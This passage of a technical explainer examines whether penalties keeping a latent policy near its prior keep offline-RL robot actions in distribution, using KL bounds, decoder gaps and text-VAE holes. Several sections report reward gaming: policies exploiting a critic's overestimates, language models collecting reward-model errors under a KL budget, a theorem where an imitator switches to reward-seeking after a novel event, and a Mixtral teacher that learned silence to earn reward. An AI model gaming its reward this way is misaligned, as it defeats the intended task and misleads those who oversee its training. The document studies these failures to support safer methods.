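# Whether staying close to a latent prior keeps an agent's behaviour in distribution

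## Latent priors, decoders and the meaning of in distribution

Many robots now learn to handle objects from recordings. A person steers a robot arm through a task dozens of times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. In a common design, one network outputs a point in an abstract space of numbers, the latent space, and a second network, the decoder, turns that point into a movement. Because the decoder was trained on the recordings, engineers add a penalty or a limit that keeps the point in the part of the latent space used in that training, and they expect the resulting movements to stay close to the recorded ones. That expectation depends on several claims about the data, the decoder and the situation, any of which can fail on its own.

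### Why an unrecorded action is risky

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in a given state, which is everything the agent observes at that moment. The simplest way to get a policy from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. Tang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *AWLS* that even successful robot-arm demonstrations contain hesitant or roundabout stretches, which a cloned policy reproduces as faithfully as the efficient ones.

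Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no new interaction. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recorded actions, such as a person, a script or an older policy. To improve on the recordings, the agent needs to estimate which actions lead to good results. It usually does this with a critic, also called a Q-function and written Q(s, a), which is a learned estimate of the future reward that follows action a in state s.

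The trouble lies in how the critic learns. Suppose the recordings contain a step in which action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. The critic's training target for that step is

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where γ is a discount factor below 1 and π(s′) is the action that the current policy would take next. The state s′ is in the recordings, but the action π(s′) need not be. If the behaviour policy never took that action there, part of the target is a guess. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The error can go in either direction. But training pushes the policy towards whatever the critic rates highest, which selects the guesses that happen to be too high, and the next round of targets then carries those guesses back to earlier states. An agent that could act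 in the world would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and so correct the critic. Offline, no such correction ever arrives.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this can be with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained one agent by ordinary interaction and, at the same time, trained a second agent with the same algorithm on the same stored data, none of which the second agent had collected. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When they used an expert's recordings instead, the agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), performance in this setting tends to rise at first and then collapse as training continues, and adding data does not reliably prevent the collapse.

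*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines where the overrated actions lie by training critics on four standard datasets and finding the actions each critic rates highest. In one dataset, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, on a scale where 1 is the largest the robot can perform, while the critic's highest-rated actions averaged 0.95. In the other three, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the highest-rated actions averaged 0.98 or 0.99. The paper's explanation is that common neural networks continue in roughly a straight line beyond their data, so a value that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising.

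The usual remedy is to keep the policy inside the support of the behaviour policy, meaning the set of actions that the behaviour policy could produce in that state. With continuous actions almost anything has some tiny probability, so in practice researchers choose a density threshold ε and count an action as supported when its density exceeds ε. An action outside the support for its state is out-of-distribution. For discrete actions the tutorial gives a direct measure of violation:

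$$\sum_{a:\ \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\le\,\varepsilon} \pi(a|s)$$

Here π_β is the behaviour policy, and the sum is the total probability that the learned policy places on unsupported actions. The measure does not depend on how common a supported action was. A policy that always takes an action found in 2% of the recordings scores zero, as long as 2% is above the threshold. This is desirable because the best action in a mediocre dataset may be rare.

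### How a decoder turns noise into actions

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, whose decoder is the oldest of those discussed here. Training on a data item x, such as one recorded action, works as follows.

1. The encoder network reads x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the latent.
2. The computer draws a latent z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise.
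3. The decoder network reads z and outputs a distribution over possible values of x.
4. Training adjusts both networks to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs x accurately. The second subtracts a penalty when the encoder's distribution for x, q(z|x), departs from the latent prior p(z), which is usually a standard normal in every dimension. The penalty is there because generating something new means discarding the encoder, drawing z from the prior and decoding it, which only works if the decoder was trained on latents resembling such draws. The resulting distribution of outputs is the decoded prior.

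An action that suits a robot in one state may be absurd in another, so the conditional version gives the state s to both the encoder, q(z|s, a), and the decoder, p(a|s, z). Fujimoto and colleagues used such a model to propose candidate actions, then applied a small learned adjustment to each before the critic selected one. In *PLAS*, by Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), the policy outputs a latent and the trained decoder turns it into an action.

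Normalizing flows achieve the same result by passing noise through a chain of invertible transformations, so each output corresponds to exactly one latent. In the continuous version, a learned velocity field moves each noise sample along a path that ends at an action.

Flow matching trains such a field by blending a noise sample with a recorded action and teaching the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action.

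Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to recorded actions during training. To generate an action, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, which often takes 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026). In both flow and diffusion policies, the starting noise serves as the latent, and its distribution is the latent prior.

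### KL divergence

The KL in the training objective stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q departs from another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\,[\ln q(z) - \ln p(z)]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance s² against a standard normal it comes to

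$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

and independent dimensions simply add. Take a policy whose latents keep the prior's spread but sit one standard deviation off centre in each of 10 dimensions. Each dimension costs half a nat, so the total is 5 nats. A shift of two standard deviations in each dimension costs 20.

Narrowing the policy's distribution also increases its KL divergence from the prior. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation s of 0.1, the divergence is about 1.8 nats for one dimension, and it grows without bound as s shrinks to zero. A policy that always outputs a single latent for a given state, as Zhou and colleagues' policy does, is therefore infinitely far from the prior by this measure, even if that latent is typical of the prior, so it needs a different kind of limit.

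### Four conditions

Researchers often describe the protective effect of a latent space as a property of the design. In *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) write that optimizing the latent of a fixed generative model "naturally confines the resulting policy to the data manifold", the region where realistic actions lie. Zhou and colleagues argue for this by noting that, in a well-fitted model, the behaviour policy's probability for an action equals the decoder's probability for it averaged over the prior. They conclude that a latent with high probability under the prior will decode to a probable action "in expectation".

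A prior's latents can decode well on average even if 1% of its probability is on latents that decode to nonsense. Someone drawing latents at random from the prior would get nonsense about once in a hundred draws. But a policy in training does not draw at random, and if the critic overrates the nonsense, training will steer the policy to those latents every time.

For the claim to hold in the cases that matter, then, four things have to be true:

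Condition 1: The policy's latents stay where the prior has substantial density.

Condition 2: The encoder placed training data throughout the region that the prior covers.

Condition 3: The decoder maps that whole region onto actions like the recorded ones.

Condition 4: The current state resembles the states on which the decoder trained.

A penalty or bound on the latent directly limits only how far the latent strays from the prior. It can also indirectly limit how far the outputs stray from the decoded prior, but the decoded prior is not the same as the data distribution.

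Whether the training data fills the prior's region depends on the aggregated posterior, the distribution of latents that results from encoding the whole training set. Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, set out an identity that shows why it may not match the prior. Averaged over the data, the KL term in the objective splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + I(x; z)$$

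The KL term is the sum of the mismatch between the aggregated posterior q(z) and the prior, and the mutual information, which measures how much the latent reveals about the item. Accurate reconstruction needs high mutual information, so a large KL term is not evidence of a mismatch, and a small one may only mean that the latent carries little information about the item. In trained models, a mismatch usually remains and leaves holes where the prior has density but little or no training data was encoded. Latents from these holes typically decode to outputs unlike the data.

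Bauer and Mnih's results give a lower bound on the mismatch. For a model of handwritten digits, they kept the encoder and decoder fixed and fitted a more flexible prior afterwards, which reduced the average KL from 25.8 to 24.1 nats. Because the encoder was unchanged, the mutual information could not have changed, so at least 1.7 nats of the original KL was mismatch. Later experiments measured holes more directly in models of text. Standard flow and diffusion policies largely avoid this problem because their training draws noise from the prior itself. For them, the doubt is about what the decoder does with the noise.

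That doubt applies to every decoder here. If the recordings show the arm passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a continuous decoder fed from one connected region of latents has to map some of them to motions in between, which hit the obstacle. The prior may give such latents little probability, but the agent can still choose them if a critic assigns them high value.

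The requirement on the state is easy to overlook because it always holds during offline training, where every state comes from the recordings. It can fail afterwards, when the policy's own actions lead it to new states. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) describes how a cloned policy's small deviations accumulate because it never learned to return to familiar states. In a state unlike any recorded one, there are no recorded actions to resemble, so even a latent from the exact centre of the prior does not ensure that the policy's behaviour is in distribution.

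### Ways of keeping the latent near the prior

A KL penalty multiplies the divergence by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward or from the policy's training objective. This discourages divergence but doesn't prevent it, so the policy can still move far from the prior if the critic predicts enough reward for doing so. The weight is also hard to choose. Im and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for penalties on the actions themselves, where the best weight varies with the scale of the reward, the diversity of the data and the capacity of the model. Trying many weights is feasible in simulation but expensive and risky on a physical robot.

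Zhou and colleagues confine latents to a box by squashing each dimension into the range from −2 to 2, within two standard deviations of the prior's centre. This limit is conservative in one dimension, but in 10 dimensions a policy can stay inside the box and still use latents that the prior almost never produces. The corners of the box lie about 6.3 from the centre, while a typical draw from the prior lies about 3.2 away, and fewer than 2 draws in 100,000 land as far out as a corner.

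Im and colleagues use a sphere instead, to prevent what they call norm explosion, in which an unbounded policy keeps increasing the length of its latent until the decoder's output leaves the distribution. When the number of dimensions d is large, nearly all draws from a standard normal fall in a thin shell at distance √d from the centre. They therefore force the policy's latent to exactly that distance and train the decoder on latents from the same sphere. This fixes the latent's length, but the critic can still push the policy towards any direction whose value it overestimates.

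A bounded prior is zero outside a finite region such as a box or ball, and the decoder trains on it from the start. Zhou and colleagues instead cut off a Gaussian to form a box after the decoder had finished training, so training may rarely have reached the edges of the box. With a bounded prior, the designer can make the policy's permitted region the same as the decoder's training region.

### Reward measures support only indirectly

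Most papers on these methods report reward or task success rates, neither of which measures whether the actions stayed in distribution. Tang and colleagues report that their method reached an average success rate of 62.2% over 12 simulated tasks, against 60.9% for a rival that follows the critic's gradient from the same starting policy. Unusually, they also state that their training objective does not guarantee that the generated actions stay within the support of the demonstrations.

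A good score is weak evidence that a policy has stayed inside the support of the data, since a policy can also do well after leaving it. Zhou and colleagues added an optional layer that moves the decoder's output slightly away from the data, because this can raise performance in smooth environments with limited data. A collapse in reward is somewhat more informative, since exploiting a critic's errors often leads to one, but a policy that stays inside the support can also fail if the recordings were poor. Comparing the policy's actions with the recorded actions in similar states would give direct evidence.

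## A two-cluster test and what a KL budget permits

One direct way to check a decoder is to draw many latents from the prior, decode them and see where the outputs fall. An appendix to *LAPO*, a 2022 paper on offline reinforcement learning, reports such a check on one-dimensional data from two clusters of equal size, Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 centred on −10 and 10. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent on these data, then drew 5,000 latents from a standard normal prior, cut off at −2 and 2, and decoded each one.

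Of the 5,000 outputs, 19 fell between −5 and 5. Values in that range are at least five standard deviations from either centre, so a sample from the true mixture has only about a 3 in 10 million chance of landing there. The decoder produced them roughly 13,000 times too often. The latents that produced these 19 outputs lay along a line in latent space, between the regions that decode to the two clusters.

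*LAPO* accepts that a decoder can produce out-of-distribution actions, but argues that these are few enough to have only "minor effects" on its method. Its evidence is the method's scores on 12 tasks with mixed data, where it came first on 9. Those scores make it unlikely that gaps between clusters ruined the policies on these tasks. However, they don't measure how often the policies entered such gaps, and they are weak evidence about a task where the gap contains something worse than a low reward.

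Random draws may also understate the risk from a policy that chooses its latents. *LAPO* confines its policy to the same range the test used, from −2 to 2, and all 19 latents lie inside it. A policy could therefore output one of them at every step without breaking the limit.

It would do so only if the critic gave the gap a higher value than both clusters, and there are reasons to doubt that this happens often. A critic that fits both clusters well may give the gap intermediate values, and the critics described earlier gave their highest values to unusually large actions. The line is also hard to hit. If it runs straight through the centre of the latent space, it is only about 0.01 wide, and a policy that learns by small gradient steps could jump across it. So *LAPO*'s conclusion may well be right for this gap, but the critic's shape and the line's thinness would then be protecting the policy,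 and neither comes from the limit on the latent.

### What the KL limit guarantees

A KL penalty is stricter than a box, because it charges the policy for concentrating on unusual latents. Its guarantee rests on the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state in a general form. If the same function transforms samples from two distributions, the results are at most as easy to tell apart as the originals. Write q for the policy's distribution over latents in some state, p for the prior, and g(q) and g(p) for the action distributions that result from decoding them. Then

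$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(q)\,\|\,g(p)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

This holds because anyone who has the latents can compute the actions, so the actions cannot contain evidence about their origin that the latents lack. If the decoder is invertible, as in a normalizing flow, decoding loses no information and the two sides are equal. If many latents decode to the same action, the left side can be much smaller.

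*Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2025) relies on this argument for image generation. It trains a small network to adjust the noise fed to a frozen image generator and penalizes the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and the original Gaussian. By the inequality, the penalty also limits how far the distribution of images departs from the generator's usual one.

The guarantee is about the generator's usual outputs, which for a latent policy are those of the decoded prior. The inequality also holds for a decoder with random weights, untrained on any recorded actions, and a policy close to that decoder's prior would produce mostly meaningless actions. A policy under a KL limit therefore inherits the quality of the decoded prior, good or bad, including the 19 in 5,000 outputs that the data don't contain.

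There is a practical catch as well. Eyring and colleagues replace the exact divergence with half the squared size of the adjustment, which is much easier to compute. They prove that the error is at most

$$d\,\big(-\ln(1-L)-L\big)$$

where d is the number of noise dimensions and L < 1 limits how quickly the adjustment can change as the noise changes. For L = 0.1 the bound is small in each dimension, but over 1,000 dimensions it comes to 5.4 nats. In the two-cluster problem, that would be nearly enough to put every action in the gap.

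### How often a policy can produce a rare event

To see why, let p now stand for the probability that a draw from the prior decodes into the gap, and let q be the probability that the policy's latent does. Sorting actions into "in the gap" and "not in the gap" is itself a function of the action, so the data-processing inequality applies to it too. If the policy's latents are within K nats of the prior, then

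$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; K$$

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. It grows as q rises above p, so each budget K has a largest permitted q.

For q = 1, the left side becomes ln(1/p). With p = 19/5,000 = 0.0038, that is ln(263), or 5.57 nats. For a budget of 2 nats, try q = 0.48:

$$0.48 \ln\frac{0.48}{0.0038} + 0.52\ln\frac{0.52}{0.9962} \approx 2.32 - 0.34 = 1.98$$

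This leaves almost nothing of the budget. The same calculation gives the other values:

| KL budget (nats) | Largest share of actions in the gap | Times the prior's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 15 |
| 1 | 29% | 75 |
| 2 | 48% | 127 |
| 5.57 | 100% | 263 |

Nineteen is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 30 in 5,000. The KL divergence needed to always land in the gap would then be between 5.1 and 6.1 nats, which hardly changes the conclusion.

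A policy can attain these shares exactly by drawing from the prior's gap latents with probability q and from the prior's other latents otherwise. Real policies are usually less flexible, and many output a single Gaussian. A Gaussian can still come close to the limit if the line is straight and runs through the centre. It keeps the prior's spread along the line and narrows across it until 95% of its latents are gap latents. Its KL from the prior is then about 5.5 nats, compared with a theoretical minimum of 5.1 for 95%.

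For comparison, the earlier 10-dimensional policy, shifted by one standard deviation in every dimension, has a KL divergence of 5 nats from the prior. A budget that permits this ordinary shift also permits a policy to spend most of its time in a gap like this one.

### Averaging over states

In practice, a KL penalty usually applies to the average divergence over many states, so the policy can depart far from the prior in a few states if it stays close in the rest. Suppose the gap has the same prior probability, 0.0038, in every state. Landing in the gap every time then requires a divergence of 5.57 nats, so a policy that averages 0.1 nat can do this in 0.1/5.57, or 1.8%, of states if it matches the prior in the others.

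Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a version of the bound for averages. It implies that no division of the budget can raise the overall share of gap actions above the 5.6% that an even division allows. Concentrating the budget in some states lowers the overall share but makes failure certain in those states, and training concentrates it where the critic predicts the largest gain from spending it. If a robot meets an obstacle in 1.8% of its states, an average of 0.1 nat is enough for it to take the path between left and right every time.

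A designer can avoid this by limiting the divergence separately in each state. With a limit of 0.1 nat, the gap share could not exceed 5.6% in any state, although that is still 15 times the share under the prior.

### Why the decoder fills the gap

The 19 outputs come from the decoder being continuous, not from careless training. As the latent moves in a straight line from a point that decodes to −10 to one that decodes to 10, small changes in the latent produce small changes in the output, so the output passes through every value in between, including 0. The same happens on every other path between the two points, so latents that decode into the gap must form an unbroken barrier between the two regions. In a two-dimensional latent space, such a barrier looks like the line that *LAPO* found. With many action dimensions, the output can take more paths between the clusters, but if the clusters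 are truly separate, every path leaves the data somewhere.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a quantitative version for generative adversarial networks, image generators that also decode Gaussian noise. Their theorem assumes the decoder's steepness is at most L, so moving the latent by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. For two equally common clusters separated by a distance D, the theorem caps the share of outputs that can lie on the data, and the cap falls as D grows or L shrinks. A further theorem shows that more clusters lower the cap. In a synthetic test with 25 widely spaced clusters, the share of valid outputs came close to zero.

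Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, extended the analysis to variational autoencoders and calculated the steepness that an exact fit would need. For two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ, the decoder's steepness must be at least

$$\sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

where D is now the distance between the centres. In the *LAPO* problem D is 20 and σ is 1, so the steepness must reach e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. No trained network comes near that.

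A steeper decoder does cross the gap faster, which leaves a thinner barrier with less prior probability. The theorem of Salmona and colleagues gives the smallest possible gap share for each steepness, and the rare-event bound turns that share into a price. For a gap from −5 to 5 with equal probability on either side:

| Decoder's greatest steepness | Least share of prior draws in the gap | Nats to land there always | Share that 2 nats permit |
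|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 0.96 | 100% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 3.2 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.40% | 5.5 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.040% | 7.8 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00040% | 12.4 | 20% |

The *LAPO* decoder puts 0.38% of random draws in the gap, so its steepness must reach at least about 1,000 somewhere. Making a decoder ten times steeper cuts the gap's share of random draws by a factor of ten, but adds only 2.3 nats to the KL needed to go there on purpose. Steepness therefore does far more to keep random samples out of the gap than to keep out an optimizer with a KL budget. It may also hinder an optimizer by thinning the latent region that decodes into the gap, which makes that region harder to hit with gradient steps of a fixed size.

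Once the decoder covers the data well, thinning the barrier further barely improves the ordinary training objective. A decoder that puts 0.38% of its probability in the gap loses only about 0.004 nats per recorded item.

Steepness can also help identify invalid outputs. Tanielian and colleagues discarded the outputs from the steepest parts of their generator. In a test with nine clusters, almost all outputs from the flattest 70% were valid. The gain was smaller on handwritten digits, where discarding the steepest 20% raised the share of valid outputs from 91.2% to 93.3% but reduced coverage of the real data from 93.7% to 91.8%. Steepness could also identify latents that a policy should avoid, without relying on the critic.

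Other remedies truncate or split the latent space. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that removing the latents that decode to points outside the data reduces the generator's error. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses several generators and learns how often to choose each one, so no single generator has to cover separate clusters.

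Diffusion models seem less affected. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, they reproduced separate clusters even though the network inside them was not very steep. Moderate stretches can multiply into a very large one over many denoising steps. But when *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) trained diffusion models on one-dimensional clusters and drew 100 million samples from each model, some samples still fell between neighbouring clusters. Fewer did so when the training set was larger or the clusters were further apart.

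### Support, and other measures of distance

Proposition 1 of *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026), a paper on offline policies that choose their noise from a bounded region, appears to show that a KL limit keeps actions inside the behaviour policy's support. If a policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy is finite in some state, the policy never takes an action there that the behaviour policy could not take. If it gave positive probability to a set of actions that had none under the behaviour policy, the ratio inside the logarithm would be infinite, and so would the divergence.

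The proposition also states that the converse is false, since a policy can stay inside the support and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that KL limits are too strict because they push the policy away from good actions that are rare in the data.

Two things weaken the reassuring half of the proposition for latent policies. First, it requires a finite divergence from the behaviour policy, whereas a latent penalty limits the divergence from the decoded prior. Second, support in this formal sense includes every action with any density, however small. If a decoder adds Gaussian noise to its output, or if an invertible flow transforms Gaussian noise over the whole space, the decoded prior has some density everywhere, so every possible action counts as supported and the proposition rules none out.

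The same is true of the data in the two-cluster test, because a Gaussian has some density at every distance from its centre. The value 0 is formally within the support of the mixture, even though it lies ten standard deviations from both clusters. Zhang and colleagues prove the converse with a similar pair, two Gaussians of the same width whose centres lie a distance μ apart. The divergence is μ²/2, which becomes very large as μ grows, yet the formal supports remain identical even when samples from the two would never overlap in practice. A useful definition of support needs the density threshold introduced earlier, and below that threshold a KL limit provides only the rare-event bound.

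Proposition 2 concerns the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If the behaviour policy leaves any actions unsupported, then for any positive Wasserstein distance, some policy within that distance of it can take some of those actions. The proof moves a small amount of probability from just inside the edge of the support to just outside it, so the distance is tiny.

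The problem is greater in a latent space because the Wasserstein distance does not satisfy the data-processing inequality. A decoder with steepness L can multiply the distance by up to L. At the barrier in the *LAPO* test, moving a latent by about 0.01 moves the output by about 10.

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, obeys a data-processing inequality, but it counts equal shifts of probability equally, however rare the event. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy raise the gap's probability by 10 percentage points, whether the prior gave it 1 chance in 250 or 1 in a billion. For the same increase, KL is larger when the event is rarer under the prior, although it grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result. Under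 a total variation limit, the only actions whose probability rises are those the agent's objective rates as optimal, which is dangerous when that objective is wrong.

### How large the critic's errors are

A KL budget limits how often a policy can reach a rare event. How much the policy gains from the event depends on how badly the critic or reward function overrates it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for language models, which developers commonly train to score well on a learned reward function, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model.

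Kwa and colleagues' main result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of very high rewards shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit. Their proof for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text.

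Suppose the reward averages zero and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 1/t gains at least about 1 in average reward. By the rare-event formula, the KL divergence needed is 0.08 nats at t = 100 and less than 0.002 nats at t = 10,000, and it keeps falling as t grows. Now suppose the reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ instead. The KL divergence needed for the same gain is about 0.94 nats at t = 100 and approaches 1 nat as t grows, so targeting more extreme events no longer reduces it.

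If the high rewards are errors, a policy can collect them without improving its true performance. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, the true value has no upper limit, and the total reward varies continuously.

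Independence matters a great deal there. In one of their examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward has errors only when the true value is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have light tails. Yet selecting for ever higher reward brings the true value back to zero, because the highest rewards come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models for language. The rewards looked light-tailed in most of their samples, though the results for one model on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for unusual text that one of the models would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable under the original language model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL penalty would have worked in that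 case. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. They also think it likely that error and true value depend on each other in practice.

For a robot, the quantity to examine would be the critic's error on actions drawn from the decoded prior. A critic with finite inputs and weights cannot produce infinite values, so the limiting theorem does not strictly apply. The outcome at a given budget depends on whether the critic's overestimates grow faster than the logarithm of the actions' rarity. Critics tend to extrapolate linearly, as found earlier, which is some reason for concern wherever the decoder can still produce actions outside the data.

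### When the reference is itself an imitation

Kwa and colleagues' theorem would hold even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of its demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues study what happens when it is only a learned imitation, as every decoder discussed here is. They first point out that KL divergences don't combine as ordinary distances do. A policy and the demonstrator can both be close to the imitation while the policy is infinitely far from the demonstrator. In their example, the demonstrator never takes a certain action, but the imitation takes it with some small probability. A policy that copies the imitation exactly then has zero divergence from the imitation and infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

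The two-cluster test has the same structure. Measured by the gap alone, the data are about 0.004 nats from the decoded prior, and a policy that always lands in the gap is 5.57 nats from it. The same policy is at least 15.1 nats from the data, and this distance would be infinite if the clusters were completely separate.

The main theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones.

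1. Choose a simple event that has never happened before, such as a date or a kind of message that is new to the agent.
2. For each explanation of the demonstrator, construct a variant that makes identical predictions until the event occurs and then switches to a policy that pursues high reward.
3. The variant is longer only by the length of the instructions for the switch, so its initial weight is smaller by a limited factor.
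4. The recorded data cannot tell the two apart, because the event has never occurred. The imitator must therefore keep giving the variant some probability.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can adopt the switched behaviour for a KL cost set by that weight.

The KL divergence required depends on how long the descriptions of the event and the objective are, plus a term for the value the policy aims at, and not on how the demonstrator would really behave in the new situation. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still novel, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. The KL divergence in their result has the same form as the KL divergence for crossing the gap. If the reference gives an option probability p, taking it with certainty requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p), whether p comes from a thin barrier in latent space or from an unlikely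 explanation.

The idealized imitator cannot run on any computer, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral. It played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. In their trials, a constant penalty was either too weak to stop a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for each conversation.

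With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also replied with silence, which the reward function scored as neutral, and this was enough for a good total reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because the original model gives high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour, but less completely. Another language model judged the original model's teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and in 85% with the 10-nat version.

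A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy do with certainty anything that the reference does once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that teachers in the training data stay silent even that often, so they infer that the agent had moved further from the data than from the model of the data. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the behaviour is simple because it is optimal, but silence was simple for a different reason.

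A robot's decoder differs greatly from the theorem's imitator, so the conclusion about novel events doesn't carry over directly. The warning about imperfect references still applies, because it assumes nothing about how the imitation was made.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in a plausible set. If the set includes the true demonstrator, a KL limit relative to this reference is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. Where the models disagree, the agent uses the leftover probability to ask for help. No practical method yet computes such a reference faithfully. A set of continuous decoders would be a doubtful substitute because, when the data form separate clusters, every decoder puts some probability in the gap between them, so the set excludes the true demonstrator.

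## Holes in the latent spaces of text models

A variational autoencoder for text encodes a sentence as a latent and decodes the latent back into words. Text is a convenient place to look for holes because anyone who reads a decoded sentence can see whether it is broken, while faults in a robot's joint movement are less obvious.

### Empty regions and jumps

Researchers use the word "hole" for two different things. One is the empty region described earlier, where the prior has density but the encoder placed little or no training data. The usual measure of emptiness is −ln q(z), where q is the aggregated posterior.

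A jump is a place where two neighbouring latents decode to very different outputs. Its score is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{distance between the two outputs}}{\text{distance between the two latents}}$$

This is a local version of the decoder's steepness. Either kind of hole can occur without the other, since a decoder's output may change gradually across an empty region or abruptly in a region full of training data.

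Li, Peng and Lin (2021) prove in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* that the jump score flags every latent that the emptiness score flags. Glazunov and Zarras (2023) repeat this result in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*. But Li, Peng and Lin's proof uses an altered emptiness score, which averages the negative log-likelihoods under each training item's own distribution. The original score uses the likelihood under all of those distributions combined.

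A test for jumps can't replace a test for emptiness, because the altered score can be lowest in an empty region. Suppose the encoder placed half the data around −10 and half around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The original score is about 51 at the midpoint and 1.6 at each cluster, so it correctly marks the middle as empty. The altered score is about 51 at the midpoint and 101 at each cluster, so the empty middle appears safest.

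### Shifting the sentiment of a review

In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020) looked for empty regions in the latent space by trying to reverse the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They trained a model with an 80-dimensional latent and found one dimension whose value alone predicted a review's sentiment about 75% of the time. They then shifted only that dimension and decoded the result.

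| Shift | Reviews with the intended sentiment | Overlap with the original wording (BLEU, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 27% | 27.9 |
| Two standard deviations | 57% | 11.7 |
| To the training data's extreme value | 88% | 4.6 |

A large shift changed the sentiment but lost the content. In one example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte".

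Xu and colleagues tested whether the shifted latents had left the training region. They estimated the aggregated posterior as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each training review, and computed the negative log-likelihood of the latents of 1,000 test reviews under this mixture before and after the shift. Larger shifts made the latents less likely.

The dimension had taken each of the extreme values for some training review, so a box drawn around the training latents would normally have allowed them. But their combination with the other 79 values was unfamiliar.

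Still, extreme values are unlikely under any bell-shaped distribution, even one without gaps. So Xu and colleagues also tested whether the latents formed one connected cloud. They drew 100,000 latents from the encoder's distributions for training items and applied an existing method called the mapper algorithm:

1. Give each latent a single number, the sum of its coordinates.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals.
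3. Within each interval, group latents that lie close together.
4. Draw each group as a dot and link two dots if they share a latent.

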